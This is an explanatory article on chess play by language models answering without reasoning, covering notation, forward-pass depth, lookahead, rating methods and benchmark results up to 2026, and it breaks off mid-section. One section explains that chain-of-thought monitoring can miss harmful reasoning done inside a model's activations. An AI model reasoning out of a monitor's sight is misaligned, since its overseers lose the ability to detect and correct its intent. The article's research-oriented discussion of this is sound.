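# Chess and board-game play by general-purpose language models answering without reasoning

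## What it means for a language model to play without reasoning

General-purpose language models are neural networks that learn to predict text, and they power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Nobody designed them for board games, but they can play chess, tic-tac-toe and Connect Four if someone writes the game down as text and asks for a move. Most current models write a chain of thought, which is reasoning in more or less ordinary language, before they answer. Users can often switch that step off. An immediate answer is a move that a model gives without first writing any reasoning, visible or hidden.

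Since 2023, researchers and hobbyists have measured this kind of play in full games, puzzles and artificial positions, and have tested how it changes with the prompt. The results are uneven. On one public rating list, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model from 2023, still ranked above every newer model tested without reasoning in November 2026. Much of the interest is in how the network chooses a move. A strong human player thinks about what the opponent will do next. A model that finds a good move may have computed future moves internally, or it may have used a method that takes less computation, and the move alone doesn't show which.

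### One position in two notations

Chess players record games in PGN, a text format with a header followed by numbered moves. A short example, with invented players:

```
[White "Player A"]
[Black "Player B"]
[WhiteElo "2400"]
[BlackElo "2350"]

1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5
```

The capitals K, Q, R, B and N stand for king, queen, rook, bishop and knight, and a move without a capital is a pawn move. The letter and digit name the square where the piece lands. A ply is one move by one player. This game is five plies old, so Black moves next. The opening is the Ruy Lopez, which players have analysed for centuries.

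FEN describes the same position in one line, without the moves that led to it:

```
r1bqkbnr/pppp1ppp/2n5/1B2p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQK2R b KQkq - 3 3
```

The first block lists the board row by row, starting from Black's side, with capitals for White's pieces, lowercase letters for Black's and digits for runs of empty squares. The rest records that Black is to move, both sides may still castle in both directions, and no en passant capture is available. It also records that three half-moves have passed since the last pawn move or capture and that the game is at move three.

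A PGN prompt lists a game's moves but not where the pieces stand, so the model has to work out the position from the moves, a task known as state tracking. "Nf3" gives only the knight's destination. The model must infer which knight moved, and from where, from the rules and all the earlier moves. After forty moves, that is a lot to track. FEN gives the position directly, although the model must still unpack a string like "1B2p3" into eight squares. Models have probably seen much less FEN than PGN in training, since the big public collections of games are in PGN. *Playing chess with large language models* (Carlini, 2023), an early test of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, reported that the model was good only when it had the full text of the game. The puzzles Carlini wanted to use came as FEN, so Carlini had to look up the game behind each puzzle and feed in its moves. A poor score may therefore reflect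 trouble reading FEN or losing track of the position in PGN, and not necessarily bad judgement about moves.

### Asking for the move

A completion model takes raw text and continues it. Some completion models are base models, trained only to continue text. Others, such as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, have also been tuned on instructions. Carlini sent that model a header naming Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen, with ratings of 2900 and 2800, followed by the moves so far, and took the next bit of text as the model's move. The program then added the opponent's reply and sent the whole record again. In this setup, the model predicts how a game record continues. This usually produces decent play, because most games that people post online are decent. The predicted move can also be a bad one. When Carlini opened with the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White moves the king out on move two, the model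 moved its own king out in reply, much as people do when they recognize the joke.

A chat model is further tuned for conversation and takes alternating user and assistant messages, so it receives the position inside a message, along with instructions. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, gave each model a FEN string and asked for the best move in two notations, then a rationale of at most three sentences. Because the rationale comes after the move, the rationale cannot have helped the model find the move.

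Models do not always comply. Of 1,500 responses from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 201 opened with free-text reasoning, against the instructions, and ran on until they hit the length limit. There is a second wrinkle in that study. It used each provider's lowest reasoning setting, and for GPT-5 the lowest setting was "minimal", which is not quite none. (Pleiss and colleagues call models in this state "base models", although all of them are chat models.)

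In a 2026 LessWrong post, Subramani used a stricter procedure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A developer message told the model to give its final answer on the first token, and Subramani checked that OpenAI's interface reported zero reasoning tokens for all 540 samples. The questions were chains of general knowledge and a few puzzles. None involved chess, but the same check would work for a move.

### How much computation fits into an immediate answer

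Language models read and write in tokens, chunks of text that are often shorter than a word. The network produces each token with a forward pass, which is one run through all its layers. Nearly all current models are transformers, in which each layer can read what the layer below computed at the current position in the text and at every earlier one. Information moves up through the layers and forward along the text, and it can return to the first layer only if the model writes a token and reads it again.

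A language model can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence within a single pass. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) calculates this limit for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. It counts the longest chain of elementary operations, such as additions and multiplications, between one readable token and the next. For the largest Gemma 3 model, the chain has at most 11,322 + 20·log₂T operations, where T is the number of tokens in the text. Doubling the length of the text raises this limit by only 20 operations. A long game record therefore gives the network more text to work with but allows hardly any more sequential steps.

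Brown-Cohen and colleagues also point to a result from complexity theory that, under widely believed conjectures, low-depth circuits cannot solve certain planning problems. This suggests that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one pass. The result concerns how difficulty grows with problem size, so it does not establish how many plies of chess a network could plan in one pass.

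The model can, however, spread its computation across the text. While it processes "2. Nf3", it may already update an internal representation of the board, which it can reuse at later tokens instead of computing it again. Indirect evidence that extra tokens help comes from mathematics. Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, reported that immediate answers improve substantially when the prompt states the problem more than once. Repetition gives the network more tokens at which to compute while adding almost no depth.

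A move may also take more than one pass through the model. Depending on how the model splits text, "Nf3" can be one, two or three tokens, and each token after the first gets another pass through all the layers. But if the first token is "N", the move has to be a knight move, so any planning that decides which piece to move must be finished by then. In the Ruy Lopez position above, Black's main choices include 3...Nf6, 3...Nd4 and 3...a6. After writing "N", a model can still choose between the two knight moves but can no longer play the pawn move.

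An error in Carlini's games shows how literally the model continues text. In PGN, kingside castling is "O-O" and queenside castling is "O-O-O". When an opponent castled kingside and the prompt ended without a space after the move, the model added "-O", which changed the opponent's move to queenside castling.

Some models may not run a fixed number of layers for each token. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's Astra uses recurrent depth, meaning that the network passes through some of its layers repeatedly before it produces a token. OpenAI's researchers responded that they had limited the looping. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of its frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. They also found that, among models with downloadable weights, depth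 correlates closely with the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. Designs that feed internal states back without turning them into text could increase depth greatly.

### Latent lookahead and its two rivals

Latent lookahead is computation inside the network that represents future moves and uses them to choose the present one. If a network carries information about a likely reply but that information does not affect its move, the network is not performing lookahead.

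In the Ruy Lopez, Black can attack the white bishop with 3...a6 without losing a pawn. White can take the knight on c6 and, after Black recaptures, take the pawn on e5 with the knight. Black then plays the queen to d4, attacking both the knight and the e4 pawn, and wins the pawn back. A model that represented this line internally and played 3...a6 because of it would be looking ahead.

A model could also play 3...a6 from recall alone if it had stored the sequence. The move has followed 3. Bb5 in a vast number of recorded games. Pleiss and colleagues count a position as known if it occurs at least 1,000 times in a database of master games from the chess site Lichess. Recall has limited use because chess has something like 10^43 legal positions, and games quickly reach positions that are not known.

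Learned patterns apply to more positions than memorized moves do. A network may have learned that it is often good to attack a bishop with a pawn, to recapture, or to give check when the enemy king has little cover. These rules depend only on the current board and apply even to positions that no one has ever seen. With enough of them, weighted well, a network might play strongly without representing any future moves. It can also combine memorized moves, learned patterns and lookahead when choosing a single move.

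Legal play is weak evidence of lookahead, because pattern recognition and lookahead are not always easy to tell apart. Carlini remarked that even a legal move takes some thinking ahead, since the model has to know whether the opponent could capture its king afterwards. But a network could sometimes get this from the current position. If Black plays 3...d6, for example, the knight on c6 cannot move, because it shields the king from the bishop on b5. A network could detect this by noticing that the bishop, knight and king are on one diagonal.

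A network's internals provide better evidence of whether it looks ahead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, a network built for chess, using tactical puzzles that are hard to judge without considering what comes next. They found that it represents future best moves and that its output depends on those representations in certain positions. This shows that a transformer can learn lookahead, but not that a model trained on general text has done so. Bad moves are also ambiguous evidence. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues, again from Leela, that a network can look ahead while its learned preferences override the result.

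### Why unwritten planning matters for oversight

Developers now supervise their models partly by reading the chain of thought for signs of bad intent. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain that this can work because a transformer has to pass any sufficiently long series of reasoning steps through written text, where a monitor can see it. But if a task is short enough for the network to handle internally, the text can look harmless while the harmful reasoning happens in the activations, the numbers that pass between layers. The research they call for includes tests of how well models reason in a single forward pass.

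Several people have since run such tests, mostly with mathematics. They usually measure a time horizon, which is how long a human needs for problems that the model solves half the time. In December 2025 Greenblatt put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 3.5 minutes without written reasoning and estimated that the horizon was doubling every nine months. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute then measured a much larger jump, from 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol to 30.9 for its successor, Astra. The institute warned that Astra's figure may be too high if the test problems had leaked into its training data.

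Subramani suspected the same and wrote new questions, each requiring a chain of facts in which one answer leads to the next. Astra answered one of them correctly in all 20 attempts and Sol in none, so leakage is unlikely to be the full explanation. Yet Astra also failed on questions that Subramani guessed a person who knew the facts would answer in under two minutes. The time a person needs therefore seems to be a loose measure of how many steps a model can chain together. Chess has some advantages as a test because every move depends on the one before, anyone can generate positions that no training set contains, and an engine can grade the answers.

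### Ratings, centipawns and random play

An Elo rating is a number for playing strength, and it has meaning only through differences. The expected score of a player against an opponent, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is

```
E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_opponent − R_player) / 400))
```

For a model rated 1600 against an engine rated 1800, the exponent is 200/400 = 0.5. Ten to the power 0.5 is about 3.16, so the expected score E is 1/4.16, or 0.24. Over 100 games the model should score about 24 points, for instance from 14 wins and 20 draws. Testers also use the formula to calculate a rating from results. If the model wins or loses every game, the implied rating difference is infinite, so they need opponents of roughly the model's strength. Common choices are Stockfish, the leading chess engine, at reduced levels, and Maia, a family of neural engines that imitate human players of a given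 rating.

Ratings from different pools of players are not comparable. chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a public list, rates one version of Google's Gemini 4, playing with reasoning, at 2243 on the Lichess scale and about 2132 on the scale used by FIDE, the international chess federation. The Lichess rating is based on 13 games and could plausibly be anywhere from 2038 to 2449.

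Centipawn loss grades single moves. An engine evaluates the position before and after the move, in hundredths of a pawn, and the loss is the drop from the mover's point of view. Pleiss and colleagues, who used Stockfish at full strength as the judge, cap it at 1,000 and give that maximum to illegal moves. As a rough guide, they treat a loss under 10 as equal to the engine's own choice, 10 to 50 as a minor inaccuracy, 50 to 100 as a noticeable mistake and anything far above 100 as a blunder. Their examples include the Ruy Lopez with Black to move:

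| Move | Chosen by | Centipawn loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3...Nf6 | Stockfish; random player | 0 |
| 3...a6 | GPT-4o; GPT-5 with moderate reasoning | 13 |
| 3...Nd4 | GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 43 |
| 3...Qc8 | GPT-3.5 | 1,000 (illegal) |

The random player picks any legal move at random. Here it happened to pick the engine's top choice, which is a good reason to average over hundreds of positions. Random play serves as a baseline for chess skill. chessbenchllm fixes the random player's rating at 400 and lets other players fall below that, even into negative numbers. In *ChessArena*, a testbed that ran 13 language models through more than 800 games, some models lost to random play, and none beat the version of Maia that imitates players rated 1100.

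A random player of this kind never makes illegal moves, but language models do. A model whose legal moves are sensible can still score below random if it often makes illegal ones. Pleiss and colleagues therefore also compute the loss over legal moves only and divide it by the random player's loss on the same type of position. A value near 1 means the model's legal moves were no better than random.

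## Full games played by gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct

OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on 18 September 2023 to replace its older completion models. OpenAI's *gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct* page says only that it has "Similar capabilities as GPT-3 era models", and nothing in OpenAI's description suggested that it could play chess well. On the day of the release, people on X posted chess games that it had won.

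### The first reports

In the best-known post, Slatton (2023) estimated the model's strength at around 1800 Elo. Slatton had earlier tried and failed to build a GPT-4 chess bot rated about 1000. Even with descriptions of the board and written reasoning, GPT-4 lost badly to an engine that searched only one ply deep. Slatton prompted gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct with only a PGN record that imitated a grandmaster game.

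Slatton played the model against Lichess's Stockfish, entering Stockfish's moves by hand. The model readily beat level 4, which Slatton rated at 1700, and "loses respectably" to level 5, rated at 2000. It never tried an illegal move. In one win it sacrificed material in the opening and later gave checkmate with a pawn and king, after letting the opponent promote a pawn that didn't help. The figure of 1800 is therefore an estimate between the two levels' ratings, based on a small number of games, and is only as accurate as those ratings. Someone who quickly repeated the win against level 4 wrote its rating as "1700?".

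Slatton also noticed that in games the model lost to stronger versions of Stockfish, it would make a bad move and then correctly predict the Stockfish reply that exploited it. He did not count how often this happened, but he concluded that a tiny amount of added search might lift the model above 2000. The model may not have looked one ply ahead when it chose the bad move. It may also have been predicting a mistake that a human player would make in that position, in which case it could have represented the refutation and played the move anyway.

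Four days after the release, Carlini described a short Python program that removed the need to type moves by hand. It sent the model the game record under a Kasparov–Carlsen header and passed the replies to a Lichess bot, which anyone with a Lichess account could challenge. The model made no invalid moves in at least a few thousand. It beat Carlini, a casual player, whereas GPT-4 could not get through a game against Carlini without a few illegal moves. Carlini played a few dozen games that reached positions never seen online and still found the model's play remarkably good, so it cannot have relied only on recalling whole positions. Carlini did not estimate the model's rating.

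Adam Karvonen then automated the matches, running 150 games against Stockfish and 30 against GPT-4. His estimate, according to the results quoted in Slatton's thread, was again about 1800. Of the model's 8,000 moves, 99.7% were legal, and the longest game ran to 147 moves. The remaining 24 or so illegal moves can have occurred in at most about 13% of the 180 games. The games against GPT-4 are weaker evidence of the model's strength because many of GPT-4's losses came from its own illegal moves, according to a LessWrong link post, *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess by dynomight*.

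### Acher's 573 games

*Debunking the Chessboard* (Acher, 2023) is the most detailed test from that month. On a budget of 100 dollars for several OpenAI models, Acher collected 573 games by gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The model played 439 of them against Stockfish 16 at reduced skill levels, with estimated ratings from 1300 to 2000, and 61 against an opponent that moved at random. In the other 73, it took over against Stockfish after a series of random opening moves.

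The prompt was a PGN header for an invented world championship game between Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi. Acher also tried a header with a minor tournament in Rennes, garbled names and lower ratings, and found no significant difference. Text-davinci-003, an older completion model, made an illegal move in 72 of its 73 games, so a prompt in the form of a game record was not enough by itself to ensure legal play.

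Against Stockfish, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct scored 142 points. An illegal answer ended 70 of the 439 games, or 16%. Those 70 errors are only 0.3% of the 23,066 moves played, because games averaged about 50 moves. People have quoted one percentage or the other depending on the point they wanted to make.

Most of the 70 were not chess moves. In 53 games the model wrote "1-0", the notation for a White win, or the beginning of it. It was playing Black in nearly all of these. Acher had Stockfish evaluate 48 of the positions. White had a forced mate in 19 and a large advantage in 25, and the other 4 were unclear. This could be resignation, or a text predictor ending a game record where such records usually end. The header may have encouraged it, since both of Acher's versions gave the result as 1-0. Carlini, whose header gave the result as a draw, encountered no invalid moves.

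Another 11 games ended with an unfinished pawn promotion, such as "gxh8=" with no piece named, or with the start of a written comment. That leaves six games, 1.4% of the total, in which the model gave a complete but illegal move.

The rating depends on how the "1-0" games are scored. Acher used FIDE's method, which takes the opponents' average rating and adds or subtracts an amount based on the score. The model scored 38% in the games without an illegal answer, or 32% if every illegal answer counts as a loss. Working backwards from either result gives an average opponent rating of about 1830.

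| Games against Stockfish | Rating, leaving out games with an illegal answer | Rating, counting them as losses |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1743 | 1696 |
| Model plays White | 1725 | 1715 |
| Model plays Black | 1809 | 1671 |
| Temperature 0 | 1789 | 1742 |
| Temperature 0.8 | 1573 | 1519 |
| Temperature 0, second header | 1808 | 1752 |

The second column is safer, as the rows for White and Black show. Leaving out the games that ended in "1-0" mostly removes games the model lost as Black, which makes it look better with Black than with White. Counting those games as losses makes it look better with White.

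Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At 0 it always chooses the most probable token, and at 0.8 it sometimes chooses a less probable one. Acher considered temperature 0 the fairer condition and settled on an Elo rating of 1750, give or take 50. The margin is a judgement about all these choices, not a calculated confidence interval.

### Why the estimates differ

Chance explains only a little of the spread in ratings. With 439 games and a score near one third, random variation would move a rating by roughly 35 points in either direction, whereas changing the temperature moved it by more than 200.

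The ratings of the opponents are a larger problem, because every estimate from September 2023 depends on the rating assigned to a weakened Stockfish. Lichess numbers its levels from 1 to 8, while Stockfish's skill settings run from 0 to 20, so "level 5" can mean two different opponents. The official ratings for the skill settings also assume a particular thinking time. According to *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (Karvonen, 2024), Stockfish's developers allowed 120 seconds per move when they rated level 0 at 1320, but a hobbyist who wants thousands of games will allow a fraction of a second.

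Thinking time hardly matters for the weakest setting, level 0. When Karvonen played it against itself for 1,000 games at 0.1 seconds per move, it scored 51%, and it still scored 45% when the opponent had a hundred times as long. Higher settings are more sensitive to time. In comments on LessWrong under the name karvonenadam, Karvonen reported that level 15 beat level 9 in about 65% of games at 0.01 seconds per move, which corresponds to a difference of around 100 rating points. The official difference is about 300. A tester who gives a strong setting very little time but uses its official rating will therefore overrate both the opponent and the language model. This error affects the ratings that matter most for testing gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which needs opponents rated about 1700 to 2000 for an informative match.

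Acher avoided time limits by fixing the search depth, but used ratings that came from a discussion among Stockfish users and applied to a specific version of the engine. The agreement between the estimates of 1750 and 1800 is therefore less impressive than it looks, because all of the early testers relied on ratings of this kind.

### The rating in 2026

A later measurement, against different opponents, comes from chessbenchllm, a public rating list run by an independent developer. On 15 November 2026, the list rated gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct at 1643, with a 95% interval from 1545 to 1741. The model had played 118 games, with 56 wins, 23 losses and 39 draws, and its first attempt at a move was legal 99.6% of the time. The list still marked it as the top non-reasoning model. The best of the newer models labelled "no thinking" was rated 645.

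The list uses Glicko-2, a refinement of Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is. Its scale is tied to Lichess Classical ratings through a few engines with fixed ratings, including two versions of Maia. The fixed engine closest in rating to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct is the Maia that imitates players rated 1100, which is rated 1628 on this scale. The two should score about equally over a long match.

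The gap between 1643 and Acher's 1750 is probably wider than the apparent 100 points or so, because 1643 is a Lichess rating and Acher treated 1750 as a FIDE rating. Lichess ratings run higher than FIDE ratings at this level. The list converts a Lichess rating of 1740 to about 1470 FIDE and gives no conversion below 1715. By the same conversion, a FIDE rating of 1750 corresponds to about 1980 on Lichess, which would put the two results roughly 340 points apart.

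The test format may account for part of this. chessbenchllm describes a prompt that contains the FEN, a drawing of the board and the list of moves, and asks for a move written as its starting and landing squares, such as "e2e4". It describes no separate prompt for completion models. If gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct received this prompt, it was continuing a text much less like an ordinary game record than Acher's. However, chessbenchllm is more lenient about illegal moves, since a player gets one more try before forfeiting.

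Draws may have lowered the rating too. The chessbenchllm game log lists ten games from 22 April 2026 in which the model faced the random mover. It won eight, one of them in three moves, and drew the other two after 46 and 50 moves because the same position had occurred five times. Nine points out of ten against an opponent rated 400 would, by itself, imply a rating of only about 780. A single rating is based on the assumption that a player who can compete with decent opponents will also beat a very weak one almost every time, which this model does not quite do. The list's developer also expects language models to do worse against people than their ratings suggest, since people are better at finding and exploiting a systematic weakness.

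### The hidden-engine hypothesis

No other OpenAI model played chess nearly as well, so some people suspected that OpenAI was passing chess prompts to a conventional engine. One commenter in the Hacker News discussion *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess* said this would be a scandal if true. It would also make the games useless as evidence about language models.

The illegal answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that a separate chess engine chose the moves, because an engine returns legal moves. The answers Acher recorded include the start of a clock annotation and a comment that begins with the name "Leko", presumably for the grandmaster Peter Leko. Files of annotated games contain many such fragments, and a model trained on those files would reproduce them. A separate engine would also play at the same strength at any temperature, since temperature affects only how the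 language model picks its tokens, but the model's rating was more than 200 points lower at the higher setting.

The model's choice of moves also suggests that it was not using a hidden chess engine. The clearest example is Carlini's Bongcloud game, where the model gave a reply that people play for fun, as Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura once did against each other. An engine trying to win would have developed its pieces. Carlini also published a game in which the model reached a strong position against Carlini's coworker, then gave up a rook with 21. Rxg5+ for an attack that looked dangerous but did not work, and lost. People often lose games this way. The blunder is weaker evidence than the Bongcloud because Maia also imitates human mistakes, and a hidden engine of that type could have made it.

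The evidence that the model plays worse against odd moves is harder to interpret. One user quoted in Slatton's thread made awkward moves and gave away pieces to create chaos, and the model played only legal moves. It eventually made an illegal move in the same user's previous game, which was a normal one. Acher's 73 games with random openings produced only two illegal moves, but Acher did not compute a rating from them because the random moves usually left one side with a clear advantage. The repetition draws against the random mover are stronger evidence of a weakness, since an ordinary engine of similar strength would probably beat such an opponent. Carlini also found that the model played worse from a position reached by implausible moves than from the same position reached by plausible ones, although an engine needs little more than the position to choose a move.

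The results can also be explained without a chess engine. Karvonen trained a network with 50 million parameters, far smaller than any plausible estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, to predict the next character in records of chess games. It never received the rules or a picture of the board. After one day of training, it played at about 1300 Elo and 99.8% of its moves were legal. Another version reached 1500 after a few more days. The small model's play was uneven too. In Karvonen's follow-up, *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, its win rate against the weakest Stockfish setting dropped from 70% to 17% when the game began with 20 random moves.

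Nobody outside OpenAI could inspect the system, so a chess engine could have supplied an occasional move. But the only argument for this was that a language model could not play so well, and Karvonen's experiment largely refutes that. OpenAI may have trained the model on an unusually large number of chess games, but the moves would still come from the network.

### Withdrawal and what can still be checked

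The model is no longer generally available. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page shows that the company announced its retirement on 26 September 2025 and scheduled the shutdown for 28 September 2026. By 18 November 2026, OpenAI had removed it from the list of models awaiting shutdown, which is consistent with a shutdown on schedule. Microsoft, which offered the same model through its Azure cloud service, had planned to retire it there in November 2025. The rating of 1643 therefore appeared on the rating list after the model was withdrawn, but at least some of the games used to calculate it date from April.

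OpenAI offers no direct successor to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. When it announced the retirement of its older completion models in 2023, it wrote that it had no plans to release new models through that interface. It suggests gpt-5.4-mini and gpt-5-mini as replacements. With minimal reasoning, gpt-5-mini is rated −386 on chessbenchllm, about 2,000 points below gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Two of the chat models that Acher used for comparison, gpt-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo, had a shutdown date of 23 October 2026, so the original comparison cannot be repeated either.

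OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown. Without such an arrangement, nobody outside the company can rerun Acher's matches, try Carlini's header with a different result, or count how often the model predicts the refutation of its own blunder. OpenAI never released the weights, so researchers can't search the network for representations of future moves either. They can still use an engine to grade every move in the saved games, but those records don't include the other moves to which the model gave a high probability.

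## Full games played by chat models, from 2023 to 2026

Chat models had a poor reputation at chess when gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct appeared, but early reports conflicted. Later tests covered far more models and games. Most of those models, playing without reasoning, did no better than random play. The tests differ considerably in what they count as playing without reasoning.

### Conflicting reports from 2023

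In 2023 a ChatGPT user had the default GPT-3.5 chat model play 19 half-hour games on Chess.com. It won 11, lost 6 and drew 2, and finished with a rating of 1402. The user told ChatGPT to act as a grandmaster who had to win in as few moves as possible, asked for no explanation, and included the full list of moves in every prompt.

The user made some generous and some harsh decisions. The user counted an illegal move as a resignation, so some of the losses may have come from illegal moves, but the write-up does not give the number. The user awarded one of the draws after the opponent had been away from the keyboard for half the game. When ChatGPT once answered with ten moves that ended in its own checkmate, the user asked again in a new chat. One reader objected that the model had learned more opening theory than its opponents could have, which gave it good early positions and inflated its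 rating.

The same user tried GPT-4 in two games and got many illegal moves. Carlini and Slatton had similar trouble with GPT-4, as the previous section described. It seemed odd that OpenAI's stronger model was worse at chess, and the user suggested that GPT-4 might just need a different prompt.

Later results fit the reports about GPT-4 much better than they fit the 1402 rating. The public rating list that puts gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct at 1643 puts two versions of the GPT-3.5 chat model at −250 and −500, far below random play. The rating scales differ, but by far too little to explain the gap. The prompt may explain part of it, since a bare list of moves resembles a game record. A person copying moves by hand can also interpret an untidy answer that a program would reject. OpenAI also updated the chat model several times, so the version that scored 1402 may not be on the list.

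### How the rating list works

The list's prompt includes the position, the moves so far, and any chain of thought the model wrote on an earlier turn. Each model starts with a rating of 1500 and a very wide margin of error, which narrows as results come in.

The developer set the random mover's rating at 400 without measuring it, because Lichess allows no lower rating. The other players with fixed ratings are the two versions of Maia, at 1628 and 1816, and Eubos, an engine that searches ahead, at 2357. All the chat models labelled "no thinking" are rated below 1628, where the random mover is the only fixed player, so their distance from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct is less certain than their order.

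Illegal moves decide many of the games, because a player forfeits on its second one. GPT-4's first attempt at a move is legal 86.9% of the time, so on average it would make its second illegal move after about 15 moves. GPT-5.2's is legal 97.5% of the time, so it would last about 80 moves. On 2 December 2025 Claude Opus 4.1 won six games against weaker chat models, all by move six, because each opponent made two illegal moves. The random mover has won 1,458 of its 2,003 games, and most of those wins must be forfeits, since random moves seldom produce checkmate.

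The ratings below are from 15 November 2026. The last column gives the average cost of a game at the provider's prices.

| Model, without reasoning | Released | Rating | 95% interval | Games | Legal at first attempt | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 6 | −82 to 95 | 204 | 86.9% | $0.15 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | −209 | −297 to −121 | 199 | 81.5% | $0.06 |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | −53 | −141 to 35 | 211 | 83.5% | $0.01 |
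| GPT-4.1 (minimal) | April 2025 | 122 | 34 to 210 | 204 | 89.8% | $0.01 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 220 | 100 to 340 | 54 | 91.2% | $0.02 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 487 | 373 to 600 | 59 | 96.1% | $0.21 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 645 | 534 to 757 | 68 | 97.5% | $0.89 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 172 | −110 to 455 | 8 | 93.2% | $0.02 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 103 | −90 to 295 | 20 | 93.1% | $0.06 |
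| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 292 | 204 to 380 | 202 | 95.2% | $0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 303 | 215 to 391 | 202 | 95.0% | $0.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 175 | 26 to 324 | 30 | 90.1% | $0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 7 | −271 to 285 | 9 | 93.4% | $0.41 |

### Newer models are not reliably stronger

OpenAI's models got worse at full games from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo, improved for about a year and a half up to GPT-5.2, and then got worse again. Anthropic's got worse from Opus 4.1 onwards. Only some of these changes are too large to be due to chance.

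The margin of error for the difference between two ratings is found by squaring half the width of each interval, adding the squares and taking the square root. If the difference is larger than this margin, chance is an unlikely explanation. The difference between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 is 542 and the margin is about 222, so GPT-5.2 really did better on this test. It also beat GPT-5.4's rating by more than the margin, even though GPT-5.4 had played only eight games. The change from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 is well above its margin, but the change from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 is slightly below its margin.

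GPT-4 Turbo is 215 points below GPT-4, with a margin of about 124. This drop is better evidence than the one after GPT-5.2, because GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo each played about 200 games and neither has a reasoning mode that could have confused the comparison. There was a similar drop between models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Its V3.1 model without thinking is 143 points below the March 2025 version of V3, and both played more than 270 games.

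The decline in the Claude models is much less certain. Opus 4.5 could easily be as strong as Opus 4.1. The difference between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.6 is 296 points, just above the margin of 292, but Opus 4.6 lost all nine of its games, and searching a long table for the largest drop will usually turn up one that barely clears the margin. Ratings based on a handful of games can be close to meaningless. Four models on the list lost every game they played (one, one, three and five games), and all four have a rating of −48 with the same interval.

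GPT-5.5 came out three years after GPT-4 and is rated 97 points higher on the list when it plays without reasoning. The margin of error is about 211 points, so the difference is too small to tell which model is stronger, although GPT-5.5 makes fewer illegal moves.

The list has no results without reasoning for the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2. The only model from after April 2026 labelled "no thinking" is a DeepSeek model, which has played one game. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct outranks every newer model tested without reasoning, but most of those models date from between 2023 and the spring of 2026.

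### Written working in "no thinking" runs

The cost column gives a reason to doubt the best two ratings in the table. Without thinking, GPT-5.2 cost 89 cents a game and GPT-5 cost two cents. Prices per token differ between models, so it is safer to compare each model's cost without thinking to its own cost with reasoning. GPT-5.2 cost $1.34 a game at high reasoning, so its "no thinking" runs cost about two thirds as much. GPT-5.1's runs without thinking cost about 6% as much as its runs at high reasoning, and GPT-5's cost less than 1% as much as its runs at medium reasoning.

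GPT-5.2's games cost 44 times as much as GPT-5's, and longer games explain a little of the difference. GPT-5 would make its second illegal move after about 23 moves on average, while GPT-5.2 usually gets to the end of a game. The log includes draws at a 100-move limit, so length could account for a factor of about four.

The likely explanation is that GPT-5.2 often wrote out some analysis before its move, and GPT-5.1 did so to a lesser extent. A "no thinking" setting turns off the separate reasoning stage, but a model can still reason in the answer itself, as Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes did in the tests by Pleiss and colleagues. The rating list's prompt also has a place for the model's earlier chain of thought, so a plan written on one turn would appear in the prompt on the next. This explanation remains an inference because the table gives costs, not token counts.

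Cost and strength also go together within OpenAI's GPT-5 family. GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 without thinking all cost less than seven cents a game and have ratings between 103 and 220. The version of GPT-5 tuned for conversation, gpt-5-chat, cost under a cent a game and is rated 256. The conversational versions of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 cost 16 and 52 cents and are rated 546 and 658. GPT-5.4 offers the clearest comparison because the list includes it at two low settings. At "no thinking" it cost two cents a game and was rated 172. At "minimal" it cost $1.10 a game and was rated 667, though it played only three games at that setting.

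If GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 wrote out their analysis, their ratings do not measure immediate answers, which would explain why OpenAI's results rose and then fell after GPT-5. The other models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 are rated between about 100 and 260, below the random mover, with no clear trend. The Claude results are less clear. Opus 4.5 cost three times as much per game as Opus 4.1, so it may have written more, but its rating is no higher.

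### The same models with reasoning

Reasoning usually makes a very large difference. The best language model on the list, gemini-4-carbon with medium reasoning, has a rating of 2243. The list doesn't include that model without reasoning, so the fairest comparisons come from older ones:

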